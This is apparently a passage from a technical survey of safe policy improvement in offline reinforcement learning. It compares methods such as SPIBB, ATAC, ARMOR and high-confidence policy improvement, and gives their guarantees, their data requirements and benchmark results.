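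The helicopter task also needs a substitute for counts. Simão and colleagues use pseudo-counts, in which each record of the same action adds at most 1, and adds more the closer its state is to the current one. They regard the lack of a good general method for measuring uncertainty as the main limitation of the SPIBB family. Existing methods came from research on optimistic exploration and were not reliable enough for a batch learner, which has to identify every uncertain action.

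### Changing only a few decisions

A hospital could also let the doctors act as usual wherever the learner has no action to recommend. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, do this with an algorithm called Decision Points RL. It considers an action only if the action has at least N∧ records and the average return after it is at least the average return from that state under existing practice. A state with such an action is a decision point. In all other states, the algorithm outputs "DEFER".

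The algorithm then plans over the decision points alone. For each action at a decision point, the data show which decision point the patient reaches next, how long that takes and what reward comes in between. These figures already reflect the doctors' behaviour, so training does not require their policy. Evaluating the result still requires it, for instance in a silent trial, where the system makes recommendations that nobody follows.

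In the example with three treatments, the average under existing practice is 0.514. With N∧ = 5, only B qualifies, since A's average is too low and C has only one record. The algorithm therefore gives everyone B, for an average of 0.55. This is slightly higher than SPIBB's average if C is poor, and slightly lower if C is excellent. With N∧ = 10, the algorithm follows the doctors' existing practice.

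Sharma and colleagues show how this can succeed where a penalty on rare pairs fails. In their example, one action leads to a "forest" of many different states, nearly all with good outcomes. Each state in the forest has few records, so Liu and colleagues' filter sets their values to the minimum and rejects the action, even though the action itself has many records and the average return after it is clearly high. Sharma and colleagues' error bounds depend on N∧ and not on the number of states and actions. A clinician can also review a short list of changes more easily than a complete new policy.

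The algorithm screens each action on the assumption that existing practice continues afterwards, so it may never accept a treatment that helps only if the follow-up care changes too. SPIBB can find such a combination if both steps have enough records, because it recalculates the values after each round of changes.

Sharma and colleagues report that SPIBB does much worse when it has to estimate the behaviour policy, whereas Simão and colleagues describe the drop in performance as small. The helicopter results suggest both can be right, since the drop was large with 3,000 steps and modest with 10,000.

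### When the baseline itself is dangerous

Copying the baseline is only as safe as the baseline itself. If the baseline on rare occasions takes an action that leads to disaster, SPIBB will keep taking that action just as often. Galesloot and colleagues apply a filter, called a shield, to both the baseline and the learner. The user has to specify which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible.

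The shield puts a margin of √(ln(2/δ_T)/(2N)) around each estimated transition probability, where N is the number of times the state-action pair appears in the data and δ_T is that transition's share of the total failure probability. For each action, it then finds the lowest probability, within these margins, of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the safest available actions are taken afterwards. It permits the action only if this probability is above 1 − θ.

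Suppose a problem has 1,000 possible transitions and a total failure probability of 0.1, so δ_T is 0.0001. An action with 200 records then has a margin of about 0.16. If 5% of those records led straight to an unsafe state, the shield must allow for a true risk of up to 21%. This exceeds a threshold of θ = 0.2, so the shield forbids the action.

The learner then removes the forbidden actions from the baseline, spreads their probability evenly over the permitted ones, and adds the forbidden pairs to the bootstrapped set. Finally, it runs SPIBB as usual. With high probability, the new policy takes only actions that the shield would rightly permit in the real environment.

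Even with this guarantee, a policy's total risk can exceed θ, because the shield checks each action separately and does not count risks already taken. Suppose a safe route to the target is always available, and a tempting alternative carries a 10% risk of disaster and otherwise returns the robot to the same place. With θ = 0.2, the shield permits the alternative every time. A policy that takes it ten times has a 65% chance of disaster.

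The improvement guarantee also changes, because it is now relative to the shielded baseline instead of the original one. Laroche and colleagues' proof assumes that the policy being copied also collected the data, which is no longer true once the shield has altered the baseline.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, with 1,000 runs for each setting. The shield helped most when data were scarce, and with large batches the shielded and unshielded versions usually performed similarly. On the largest benchmark, a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every batch size. Some of this advantage must come from the fact that only the shielded learners had advance information about which states were unsafe.

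## Proving that a new policy beats the baseline

SPIBB protects the baseline's performance indirectly, by limiting which decisions can change. Other methods compare the new policy with the baseline directly. One approach is to search for a policy that beats the baseline in every environment consistent with the data. Another is to train a policy by any means and release it only if it passes a statistical test, on separate data, for improvement over the baseline.

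### Worst-case return and worst-case advantage

In a robust decision process, or robust MDP, the learner works with a whole set of models, Ξ. The set contains every model whose transition probabilities lie within a stated error of the observed frequencies. The usual goal is the policy with the highest worst-case return over this set. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, look instead for the highest worst-case advantage over the baseline:

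max over π of min over ξ in Ξ of [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_b, ξ) ],

where ρ(π, ξ) is the return of π in model ξ. The baseline has an advantage of exactly 0 over itself in every model, so the best policy never scores below 0. If the true environment is in Ξ, that policy is at least as good as the baseline.

Their example has two possible models. The new policy makes a better first decision than the baseline, and then both take the same action in a state where the outcome is uncertain.

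| | Return in the good model | Return in the bad model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | 11 | −9 | −9 |
| Baseline | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Advantage | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A common safety check accepts a new policy only if its worst return is above the baseline's best. Here the check compares the new policy's return in the bad model, −9, with the baseline's return in the good model, 10, although only one model can be true. It therefore rejects a policy that is better by 1 in both models, and it would reject even the baseline compared with itself. Taking the difference within each model cancels the shared uncertainty.

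The two goals can also lead to different policies. Suppose a third policy avoids the uncertain state and earns 0 in both models. It has the highest worst-case return, but in the good model it earns 10 less than the baseline.

The result is similar for the 196 patients, whom pessimistic value iteration moved to the standard dose even though the doctors' mixture saves more of them. With the same margins as before, the survival rate is between 0.5 and 0.7 on the standard dose and between 0.25 and 1 on each alternative. Moving everyone to the standard dose has a worst-case advantage of about −0.24. Every other change also has a negative worst-case advantage, because the ranges overlap, so this rule keeps the mixture.

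The best policy may have to choose at random. In another of Petrik and colleagues' examples, one change gains 1 in the first model and nothing in the second, and another does the reverse. Neither change alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected gain of 0.5 in both models.

### Why the exact problem is hard

A program can find a policy's worst-case return by working backwards through the states and picking the worst transition probabilities for each action separately. It can't find the policy's worst-case advantage over the baseline this way, because where both policies take the same action, a transition that lowers the new policy's return may also lower the baseline's. Whether the transition widens or narrows the gap depends on how often each policy reaches that state, which in turn depends on the transition probabilities picked elsewhere.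 The program therefore has to choose all the transition probabilities together.

The NP-hardness result of Petrik and colleagues holds even when the new policy is fixed and the task is only to find its worst case. Their proof uses Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. They represent each variable as a state whose uncertain transition stands for "true" or "false", and set the rewards so that the advantage can fall to −2 only if some assignment satisfies the formula. A fast method for finding the worst case would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

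The problem becomes easy if the effects of the baseline's actions are known exactly. The baseline's return is then the same in every model, so maximizing the advantage is the same as maximizing the worst-case return. Petrik and colleagues' practical algorithm treats these effects as known by setting the error to zero for every action the baseline takes. These actions tend to have the most records because the baseline usually collected the data.

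Treating the baseline's estimated outcomes as exact can break the guarantee, because the reduced set of models may exclude the true one. Suppose the baseline's treatment saves 70% of patients, but only five of the ten on record survived. If another treatment saved 60% of 10,000 patients, the algorithm takes the baseline's survival rate to be 50%, switches to the other treatment and lowers survival by about 10 percentage points.

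In a 36-state simulation of customers using a website, the algorithm improved on the baseline far more than the standard robust method did when data were scarce. The policy that was best in the estimated model could be much worse than the baseline. The second test involved buying and selling electricity with a battery. This problem has 1,000 state-action pairs, but only the transitions between ten price levels were uncertain, because the physics of the battery is well understood. The algorithm did best in most cases, but the results were averaged over only five runs.

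### A two-player version for large problems

*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) extended worst-case comparison, which it calls relative pessimism, to problems that need neural networks. Its algorithm, ATAC, needs no model of the environment and uses the policy that collected the data as its baseline.

ATAC sets up a game between two procedures. The actor proposes a policy π, and the critic answers with a function f that assigns a value to every state-action pair. The score is

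L(π, f) = average over the batch of [ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ],

where a is the recorded action and f(s, π) is the average value that f gives to π's actions in the same state. The critic picks the f that minimizes L(π, f) + β·E(π, f). The term E is the squared Bellman error, which measures how badly f conflicts with the recorded rewards and next states. The critic thus looks for a plausible set of values under which π compares poorly with the recorded behaviour, and β sets how closely those values must fit the data. The actor then chooses the policy with the highest score against this critic.

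If π imitates the behaviour policy, the two parts of the score cancel on average for any f, and the score is 0. To see why the result is safe, take any policy π and consider its true Q-function:

1. With f = Q^π, the score equals (1 − γ) times π's true advantage over the behaviour policy. This is a standard identity, the performance difference lemma.
2. Q^π has no Bellman error, so the critic could have chosen it at no penalty. The critic's actual choice minimizes the score plus a penalty that is never negative, so π's score is at most the score in step 1.
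3. The actor can always get 0 by imitation, so the policy it picks scores at least 0. By step 2, that policy's true advantage is also at least 0.

This argument does not depend on β. With β = 0, rewards have no effect on the critic. If the critic's function class is rich enough, training will select a function that penalizes any departure from the data, and the actor will imitate the behavior in the data.

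In the example with three treatments, solving the game with β = 10 lowers the probability of A from 0.90 to 0.774 and raises B from 0.09 to 0.167 and C from 0.01 to 0.059. Against this policy, the critic assigns C a value of 0.76 instead of its recorded average of 1, because a single record only weakly constrains the estimate. With the same true values for A and B as before, the new policy earns 0.491 if C's true value is 0.20, 0.011 less than the baseline. If C's true value is 0.90, it earns 0.532, a gain of 0.023. As β grows, the critic has to match the recorded averages more closely, and the actor eventually always chooses C.

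So "never worse for any β" is exactly true only with unlimited data. With N records, the possible loss is proportional to

(Vmax/(1 − γ))·√(d/N) + β·Vmax²·d/((1 − γ)·N),

plus an error for imperfect optimization. Here d measures the size of the classes from which the actor and critic choose. With γ = 0.98, returns of up to 50, a d of 10 and a million records, the first term is about 8 and the second 1.25β, before a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The loss vanishes as the batch grows, provided β grows more slowly than N. The proof also requires the actor's class to contain the behaviour policy and the critic's class to contain the true Q-function of every policy the actor might propose.

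On one Hopper dataset, ATAC beat the behaviour policy for values of β from 0.01 to 10, while a version that maximized worst-case return did so only for a narrow range of β. With β tuned for each dataset by trials in the simulator, ATAC raised the D4RL score from 44 to 86 on Hopper with medium-quality data. ATAC and the other methods failed on all eight datasets of human demonstrations of robot-hand tasks. On one of these, a pen-manipulation task, the behaviour policy scored 208, ATAC 53 and plain imitation only 34. The network therefore probably could not copy the behaviour policy in practice, although copying it should have guaranteed a score of 0 in the game.

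### Any baseline, if the true model is in the class

A company may want to improve on a policy other than the one that collected its data. *ARMOR* (Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2022) handles this case using models of the environment. It starts with a class of candidate models and keeps those whose fit to the batch is within α of the best model's fit. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case advantage over a chosen baseline across the remaining models.

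They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is no worse than the baseline "with any admissible hyperparameter". This rests on three conditions:

- The class of candidate models contains the true environment.
- The set of policies under consideration contains the baseline.
- α is at least c·ln(M/δ), where M is the number of candidate models and c is a constant.

The last condition defines "admissible". It makes the margin wide enough that the true model is very likely to survive the selection. If it does, any policy that does at least as well as the baseline in every surviving model is safe, because the true model is one of them. With a million candidate models and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 17, but the theorem does not give a value for c. A larger α is always safe, but more models survive, so fewer changes look good in all of them.

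The result has no slack ζ, unlike the theorems for ATAC and SPIBB, and it does not require the data to cover the baseline. But it depends heavily on the first condition. For example, if every candidate model leaves out a drug's delayed side effect, no choice of α restores the guarantee. Xie and colleagues also show that competing with the best policy the data cover requires more than safety does. It requires the right α, and the error bound grows as coverage of either the baseline or the better policy gets worse.

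This method cannot improve some baselines. If a policy is optimal in any surviving model, no other policy can beat it in that model, so no other policy has a worst-case advantage above 0. Suppose the baseline in the three-treatment example were to give everyone C. With one record, we cannot rule out that C always works, so the method would keep this reckless policy. It also cannot improve the policy with the highest worst-case return or ARMOR's own output, so running the algorithm again on its result brings no further improvement. Xie and colleagues conclude that choosing a baseline amounts to choosing the goal of learning.

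### Testing a candidate before release

A statistical test avoids the need for a correct model. In high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), described by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the user sets a performance floor and a failure probability δ. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put a fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
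2. Use the training set to find one candidate policy, with the highest estimated return among those likely to pass the test.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return.
4. Release the candidate if the bound reaches the floor. Otherwise report that no solution was found, and keep the baseline.

The split matters because a test with a 5% error rate is reliable for a single policy, but not for the one that scores best out of many. If 100 bad policies each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be over 99%. HCPI avoids this by testing only one policy, chosen without using the test data.

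The bound has to say how well the candidate would do, using episodes in which the baseline made the decisions. Importance sampling does this by reweighting the episodes. For n test episodes with returns R₁ to Rₙ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the estimate is

ρ̂(π) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ·Rᵢ, where wᵢ = Π π(a_t | s_t)/π_b(a_t | s_t), multiplied over the decisions in episode i.

In the three-treatment example, one possible policy is to always give B. The doctors gave B with probability 0.09, so each patient who received B has a weight of 1/0.09, or 11.1, and everyone else has a weight of 0. The nine patients on B averaged 0.6, so the estimate is 9 × 11.1 × 0.6/100 = 0.6.

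The estimate of the candidate's return is correct on average if the behaviour probabilities are right and the behaviour policy has some chance of taking each action the candidate uses. If the candidate uses an action that the behaviour policy never takes, the estimate is too low on average, because returns are never negative. Missing actions can therefore cause a good policy to be rejected, but they don't make a bad policy look better.

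### How the weights grow with the horizon

Multiplying the ratios over many decisions produces extreme weights. Suppose the baseline chooses between two actions with equal probability, one of which is recommended, and the candidate takes the recommended action 90% of the time. Each decision multiplies the weight by 1.8 if the baseline took the recommended action and by 0.2 if it did not. The weights always average 1, but their spread grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The last column shows how many episodes would bring the standard error of the estimate down to 0.1 if every episode had a return of 1.

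| Decisions per episode | Largest possible weight | Standard deviation of the weight | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 64 |
| 5 | 19 | 3.3 | about 1,100 |
| 10 | 357 | 11.8 | about 14,000 |
| 20 | 127,482 | 141 | about 2 million |

If the candidate policy always took the recommended action, about one 20-step episode in a million would match it at every step and have a weight of about a million. All other episodes would have a weight of 0.

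Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, measured the problem on a simplified version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley. With 20 decisions per episode, a weighted return could reach about 2.5 billion, but the largest in 100,000 episodes was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for the largest possible value, so it gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, even though the true return lies between 0 and 1.

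Their remedy is to cut off every weighted return at a limit c. Reducing large values can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the reduced average is also a lower bound on the true one. With Yᵢ the smaller of wᵢRᵢ and c, and V the sample variance of the Yᵢ, the bound is

average of Yᵢ − √( 2V·ln(2/δ)/n ) − 7c·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The limit c must be low enough to keep the last term small but high enough to avoid discarding too much of the return. The method uses a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound. On Mountain Car the best limit was about 100, and the bound rose to 0.154.

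The bound can still require a lot of data. In a simulator built from a large company's website records, a policy for choosing advertisements over 20 steps earned an average of 0.0765 clicks per visitor, and a new policy earned about 0.086, or 12% more. It took the records of 2 million visitors to certify with 95% confidence that the new policy was better at all. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day could collect that many in a week or two, but ICU-Sepsis was built from the records of about 17,000 patients.

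### Making the test less demanding

Thomas and colleagues reduce the data requirement by restricting the candidate to a mixture of the baseline and a new policy, which keeps the ratios closer to 1. On Mountain Car, this cut the number of episodes needed for a certified improvement from 900 to 400. They also try replacing the bound with a Student's t-test or a bootstrap, which estimates the spread of the average by resampling the data. The bootstrap found improvements with as few as 50 episodes. These alternatives are only approximately valid, and the paper calls them "semi-safe". In tests that allowed a 5% error rate, the rate of wrongly approved policies was below 0.6% on Mountain Car and zero in the other tests.

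The guarantee also depends on how accurate the floor is. In these experiments, the floor was an estimate of the baseline's return. If the baseline saves 78% of patients but the estimate is 75%, a policy that saves 76% can pass without violating the guarantee, even though it is worse than the baseline.

Repeating the procedure as new data arrive adds risk. The original paper gave 2δ as the upper bound on the chance of at least one bad approval in k rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to kδ. With δ = 0.05, ten rounds could carry a risk of up to 50%, so limiting the overall risk to 5% would require δ = 0.005 in each round.

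Doubly robust estimation reduces the variance itself. It predicts the return with a learned model and uses the importance weights only to correct the prediction's errors, so when the prediction is good, the large weights multiply only small errors. In another Mountain Car experiment, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports much larger improvements with this estimator than with plain importance sampling, which could not be used to approve policies very different from the baseline. The experiment subtracted a multiple of the standard error instead of using an exact bound, so its safety guarantee was also approximate.

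### Abstaining where the evidence is weak

HCPI accepts or rejects a whole policy, so weak evidence about some patients can block a clear improvement for others. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets the candidate policy make no recommendation for some patients. The method covers a single decision between two treatments.

The learner first finds the policy with the highest estimated value and others that do nearly as well. Where two such policies disagree about a patient, the data do not clearly favour either treatment. The learner can abstain in those cases, and each abstention is scored as the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus p. A larger bonus leads to more abstentions.

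To turn this into a safe improvement method, Sawarni and colleagues train a candidate for each of several bonuses and use the baseline's choice wherever the candidate abstains. They test on held-out data whether each candidate's advantage over the baseline is above 0, starting with the smallest bonus, and release the first candidate that passes. They split the 5% error rate across five candidates, so each lower bound on the advantage is 2.33 standard errors below the estimate, compared with 1.64 for a single test.

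The test compares the two policies on the same patients, so patients for whom the policies agree add neither gain nor noise to the difference. Suppose there are 1,000 test patients, and each changed decision adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. A candidate that changes everyone's treatment for an average gain of 0.06 has a lower bound of 0.06 − 2.33/√1,000 = −0.01, so it fails. Another candidate changes treatment only for the quarter of patients who clearly benefit, by 0.2 each. Its average gain is only 0.05, but the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.5, so its lower bound is about 0.01 and it passes.

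Sawarni and colleagues compared their abstention method on synthetic data with two versions of HCPI and with a simpler approach that tests only the policy with the highest estimated value. Over more than 2,000 repetitions, their method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time, the limit they had set. With 500 records or fewer, the simpler approach did better. With 1,000 or more, their method had the highest rate of improvement and the largest average gain across the gaps they tested between the baseline and the best policy. They report the improvement rates only as plotted curves. The test relies on a normal approximation, so it is semi-safe by the HCPI paper's standard, and the experiments do not show how it would perform over a sequence of decisions.

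*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies the same kind of test to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates N answers and a scoring program selects one. Its rule chooses an N above 1 only if a lower bound on the improvement is positive, and otherwise keeps N = 1. The bounds hold simultaneously for all candidate values of N, but the guarantee of doing no worse than N = 1 is asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of large samples.

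### What each method has to know

| Method | About the baseline | About the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Robust baseline regret | Its action in every state | The rewards, and a valid error limit for every state-action pair |
| ATAC | Only its recorded actions, but it must have collected the data | A class of functions that contains the true Q-functions |
| ARMOR | Its action probabilities in every state | A class of models that contains the true one |
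| HCPI | A performance floor, and the probability of each recorded action under the policy that collected the data | No model, but future episodes must resemble past ones |
| Abstention | Its choice for each patient, and known or well-estimated treatment probabilities | No model, but the records must include whatever influenced both treatment and outcome |

A company whose software chooses actions at random can log the exact probabilities, and if its episodes are short, HCPI is a natural choice. Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that importance sampling has an advantage over SPIBB because its guarantee still holds when the number of states is infinite. For a robot with well-understood mechanics, an engineer may be able to justify a class of models for ARMOR, which also allows the baseline to come from somewhere other than the data.

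Improvement is harder to prove in hospitals, where an analyst has to estimate from the records how likely the doctors were to choose each treatment. Importance sampling multiplies the errors in these estimates across decisions. If every estimated probability is 10% too low, the weight of a 20-decision episode comes out about eight times too large, and a bad policy could pass the test. ATAC doesn't need these probabilities, but no one can confirm from the records that its class of functions contains the right functions. If doctors gave stronger drugs to patients who looked sicker in ways that nobody wrote down, both methods could misjudge the treatments, however many records the hospital had.

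## How much improvement the guarantees leave

A safe method misses some improvement whenever it leaves a good action unused for lack of data. This lost improvement is easy to measure for SPIBB, because its proof gives the number of records needed for each state-action pair, and its experiments show what happens with far fewer.

### What the proof requires on a small grid

The main test problem of Laroche and colleagues is a 5 × 5 grid that a learner must cross from the bottom left corner to the top right. It can move in four directions, so there are 25 states and 100 state-action pairs. A move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, to each side 10% of the time, and backwards 5% of the time. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are zero. Rewards are discounted by γ = 0.95 per step, so faster routes have higher returns. The baseline has an average return of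 0.4, and the best possible policy has an average return of 0.6.

Laroche and colleagues start from the simplest case, in which every pair has enough records for the learner to trust the estimated model everywhere. The number required for each pair is

N∧ = (8·Vmax² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)) · ln(2·S·A·2^S/δ).

With a maximum return of 1, a slack ζ of 0.1 and a failure probability δ of 0.05, the fraction is 8/(0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000 and the logarithm is 25.6, so each pair needs about 8.2 million records. The resulting guarantee is still fairly weak, since a slack of 0.1 is half the distance between the baseline and the optimum.

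SPIBB's theorem, which lets some pairs fall short of the threshold, has a 32 in place of the 8. For the same slack it requires about 33 million records, or fewer if the estimated improvement offsets part of the possible loss. With an estimated improvement of 0.2, the most this grid allows, 8.2 million records would be enough to rule out any loss.

The largest batches in the experiments had 10,000 episodes. The baseline takes roughly 20 moves to reach the goal, so each of these batches holds about 200,000 records in total. The formula requires 40 times that number for a single pair.

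Laroche and colleagues therefore treated N∧ as a setting to tune, and mostly used values between 5 and 20. At a threshold of 20, the first term of the theorem's slack is 128. The baseline earns only 0.4 and no return is below 0, so no policy could do worse than the baseline by more than 0.4. The new policy is still certain to obey the copying rule and to perform at least as well as the baseline in the estimated model, since neither property depends on statistics. The theorem's bound is too loose to establish whether the policy is better in the real grid, so that has to be tested in experiments.

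### How far later proofs close the gap

Much of the required data comes from the factor 2^S, which allows for every possible set of next states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removed this factor by rewriting each transition as a chain of yes-or-no questions. If a move can end in squares 1, 2 or 3, the first question is whether it ended in square 1. If it did not, the second is whether it ended in square 2. The chain gives every square the same probability as before. The rewriting is used only in the proof, so SPIBB itself runs unchanged. The required count now grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

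On the 25-state grid, this lowers the requirement from 33 million records per pair to about 18 million. A second bound, which calculates the uncertainty in a two-way outcome more exactly, lowers it to about 13 million. The reduction is greater in larger problems. With 100 states and δ = 0.1, the original theorem requires about 100 million records per pair and the second bound about 16 million. Wienhöft and colleagues call such numbers infeasible.

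Their experiments therefore compare thresholds that give the same nominal slack. A threshold of 20 under the original formula corresponds to about 11 under the first new one. With the lower thresholds, SPIBB began to improve on the grid's baseline with about half as much data, but the shared slack is still far larger than any possible loss.

Knowledge about the environment can save more data than a sharper proof. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, consider problems in which the user knows that several state-action pairs have the same transition probabilities. If a robot's wheels slip equally often in every square, the learner can pool its records of slipping from all the squares. On a gridworld and on a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, pooling cut the data needed by a factor of more than 100. They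 also remove any action whose best possible outcome is worse than what another action is sure to achieve, which requires no data. This reduced the data needed by up to a similar factor on two other benchmarks, but the remaining three had no such actions to remove.

Pooling adds a risk, because one wrong estimate affects many pairs. With a threshold of 200, the worst 1% of 1,024 runs fell below the old policy on several benchmarks, and fell further with pooling than without. At that threshold, any usual discount factor makes the theorem's slack several times larger than the largest possible return, so no policy could have lost more than the slack. Every loss therefore stayed within it, as Engelen and colleagues point out. On a simulated taxi, the slack was about 2,895. Raising the threshold to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors reduced the losses.

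The gap between theory and practice has hardly changed since. Galesloot and colleagues (2026) still described the required counts as "prohibitively large", and they ran SPIBB with thresholds of 3 and 7. *Deep SPI* (2025) notes that such bounds are usually impossible to compute in problems with many features, because they have to hold for every state-action pair.

### SPIBB and its competitors on the grid

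The theorem gives no useful guarantee at these thresholds, so the evidence for SPIBB comes from repeated experiments. Laroche and colleagues drew 100,000 batches at each of several sizes, from 10 episodes to 10,000. They trained every method on every batch and computed the true return of each resulting policy. They report the average return over all runs and the 1% CVaR, which here is the average over the worst 1,000 of the 100,000 runs.

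| Method | Average over all runs | Worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain learning (best policy for the estimated model) | Above the baseline, well short of the optimum | Far below the baseline, at times even with very large batches |
| Robust MDP (highest worst-case return) | Below plain learning | Too low to appear on the plot |
| HCPI | Cautious with small batches, slightly above plain learning with large ones | Close to the baseline |
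| RaMDP, best setting | Among the best | Below the baseline with small batches |
| SPIBB | Slightly behind the best | Above the baseline, except with low thresholds and 10 episodes |
| Relaxed SPIBB | Among the best | Above the baseline |

Plain learning improved on the baseline on average, but the average did not rise steadily with batch size. Even a large batch can contain misleading records of actions that the baseline seldom takes. For these results, Laroche and colleagues assumed the worst about state-action pairs with no records. When they assumed the best instead, as in R-Max, they found the results "awful".

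The robust method shows how much improvement can be lost in exchange for a valid guarantee. Its worst-case return is highest in the middle of the grid, where the learner has the most records. There are fewer records near the goal, so the learner stayed in the middle and never collected the reward. The method also includes a safety test that keeps the baseline if the new policy fails. With fewer than 50,000 episodes every policy failed, so a user would have had to choose between keeping the baseline and using a policy that ignores the goal.

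RaMDP subtracts κ/√N from the reward of a state-action pair with N records. It did very well with κ = 0.003. At 0.002 or below it behaved like plain learning, and at 0.004 or above it avoided the goal, as the robust method did. Laroche and colleagues calculate that the theory behind RaMDP requires a κ of about 100, more than 30,000 times the value that worked.

RaMDP's setting of 0.003 was chosen by checking each candidate against the true grid, which makes its results look better. HCPI was tuned with similar help, and its best setting was δ = 0.9, which means that the test approving each new policy had a confidence of only 10%. SPIBB depended less on careful tuning. A threshold of 20 was safe at every batch size and came close to the optimum on large batches.

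### Weak and strong baselines

To test how much these results depend on the baseline, Laroche and colleagues generated random environments with 50 states and four actions, in which each action can lead to four different states. They built baselines at nine performance levels, from 10 to 90 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100.

With the weakest baseline, plain learning and RaMDP performed best, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB was too cautious on small batches but caught up on larger ones. With the strongest baseline, relaxed SPIBB had the best average, followed by RaMDP, SPIBB and plain learning, and only the two versions of SPIBB had acceptable worst runs. SPIBB's worst runs could still lose about half the distance between the baseline and the optimum, scoring 85 when the baseline is 90 and the optimum 100. Laroche and colleagues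 regard this as a good result and say that the theory predicts it, but at a threshold of 10 the theorem would allow a loss of any size.

The pattern is partly explained by how much a learner can gain or lose from its baseline. A learner that starts from 10 can gain 90 points and would lose only 10 by falling back to random choice. One that starts from 90 can gain only 10 and would lose 90. The same estimation error therefore matters far more when the baseline is good, and the same caution gives up far more potential improvement when it is bad.

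The other part is that a weak baseline in these environments is close to random, so it tries everything and leaves few gaps in the data. Laroche and colleagues separated the two effects on the grid by keeping the baseline at 0.4 and collecting the data with a random policy. Plain learning then became safe with as few as 100 episodes, although the baseline had not changed, so its safety came from the variety of the data rather than the weakness of the baseline itself. RaMDP no longer improved on plain learning, and it was harder to improve on the baseline with HCPI.

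Their last test is a simulated helicopter that must fly across a square and leave it near the opposite corner. The learner used a neural network and pseudo-counts, and the baseline was a partly trained network with some randomness in its choices. Batches held 10,000 to 30,000 steps, with 300 training runs for each batch size and threshold. DQN without SPIBB's restriction did much worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible return. With the restriction, the average was clearly above the baseline at thresholds of 1 or more, and the worst 10% of runs were also clearly above it at thresholds of 8 or more. RaMDP did not come near the baseline at any setting between 0.001 and 0.1.

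SPIBB's advantage shrank when Laroche and colleagues made the helicopter's movements less noisy. The baseline then flew better, which left less to improve, and a few records showed more reliably what an action does.

### Benchmarks closer to working systems

Factories and trading firms usually run policies that are neither random nor careless, and they rarely experiment. *NeoRL* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) reproduces these conditions in a benchmark of 51 tasks, using simulators of walking robots, an industrial plant, stock trading and energy storage in buildings. The working policies earn about 25%, 50% or 75% of an expert's return, and most batches contain 99, 999 or 9,999 episodes. In the robot tasks, the policies acted with added noise on a fifth of the steps.

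Qin and colleagues compare each new policy with the working policy run without the noise, which is a stricter standard than the average return in the data. In one Hopper task, the noise lowers the working policy's return from 2,294 to 1,551. BCQ scored 2,072 with 99 episodes, which was better than the data, but replacing the working policy with BCQ's would still have lowered the return.

The table shows how many of the 17 tasks at each level each method improved on, meaning that its average return was higher than the working policy's. CQL, BCQ and MOPO each guard against poorly supported actions. The method in the last row trains in a learned model, as MOPO does, but has no such protection.

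| Method | Working policy at 25% of expert | At 50% | At 75% | All 51 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 17 | 17 | 11 | 45 |
| BCQ | 10 | 8 | 4 | 22 |
| MOPO | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Learned model, no protection | 7 | 5 | 3 | 15 |

Every method won less often against better working policies, as expected from the random environments. But plain learning was unsafe even against the weak policies, beating them in only 7 of 17 tasks. NeoRL's weak policies are poor but consistent, so their records leave most actions untested. Pessimism alone was not enough either, since MOPO did slightly worse overall than the learner with no protection. Some wins were tiny, such as CQL's 444 against 441 in one trading task.

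Newer methods do better on the robot tasks. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) lists average scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the expert 100. The working policies average about 48, MOPO 28.5, CQL 56.1 and VIPO, the best method listed, 73.3. VIPO closes about half the gap between the working policies and the expert.

Some of this progress disappears on harder tasks. In *NeoRL-2*, Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) added seven simulated tasks with features they had met in practice, such as delayed effects, outside disturbances and data from extremely cautious control systems. They report that current methods "often struggle to outperform" the policy that collected the data. A method from *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) has since achieved the highest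 total score and the highest score on four of the seven datasets. The best earlier method it beat was TD3+BC, which only adds a term for imitating the data to a standard algorithm. These results rank the methods against each other, but do not show whether the best one would improve on the system already running.

### When imitation does as well

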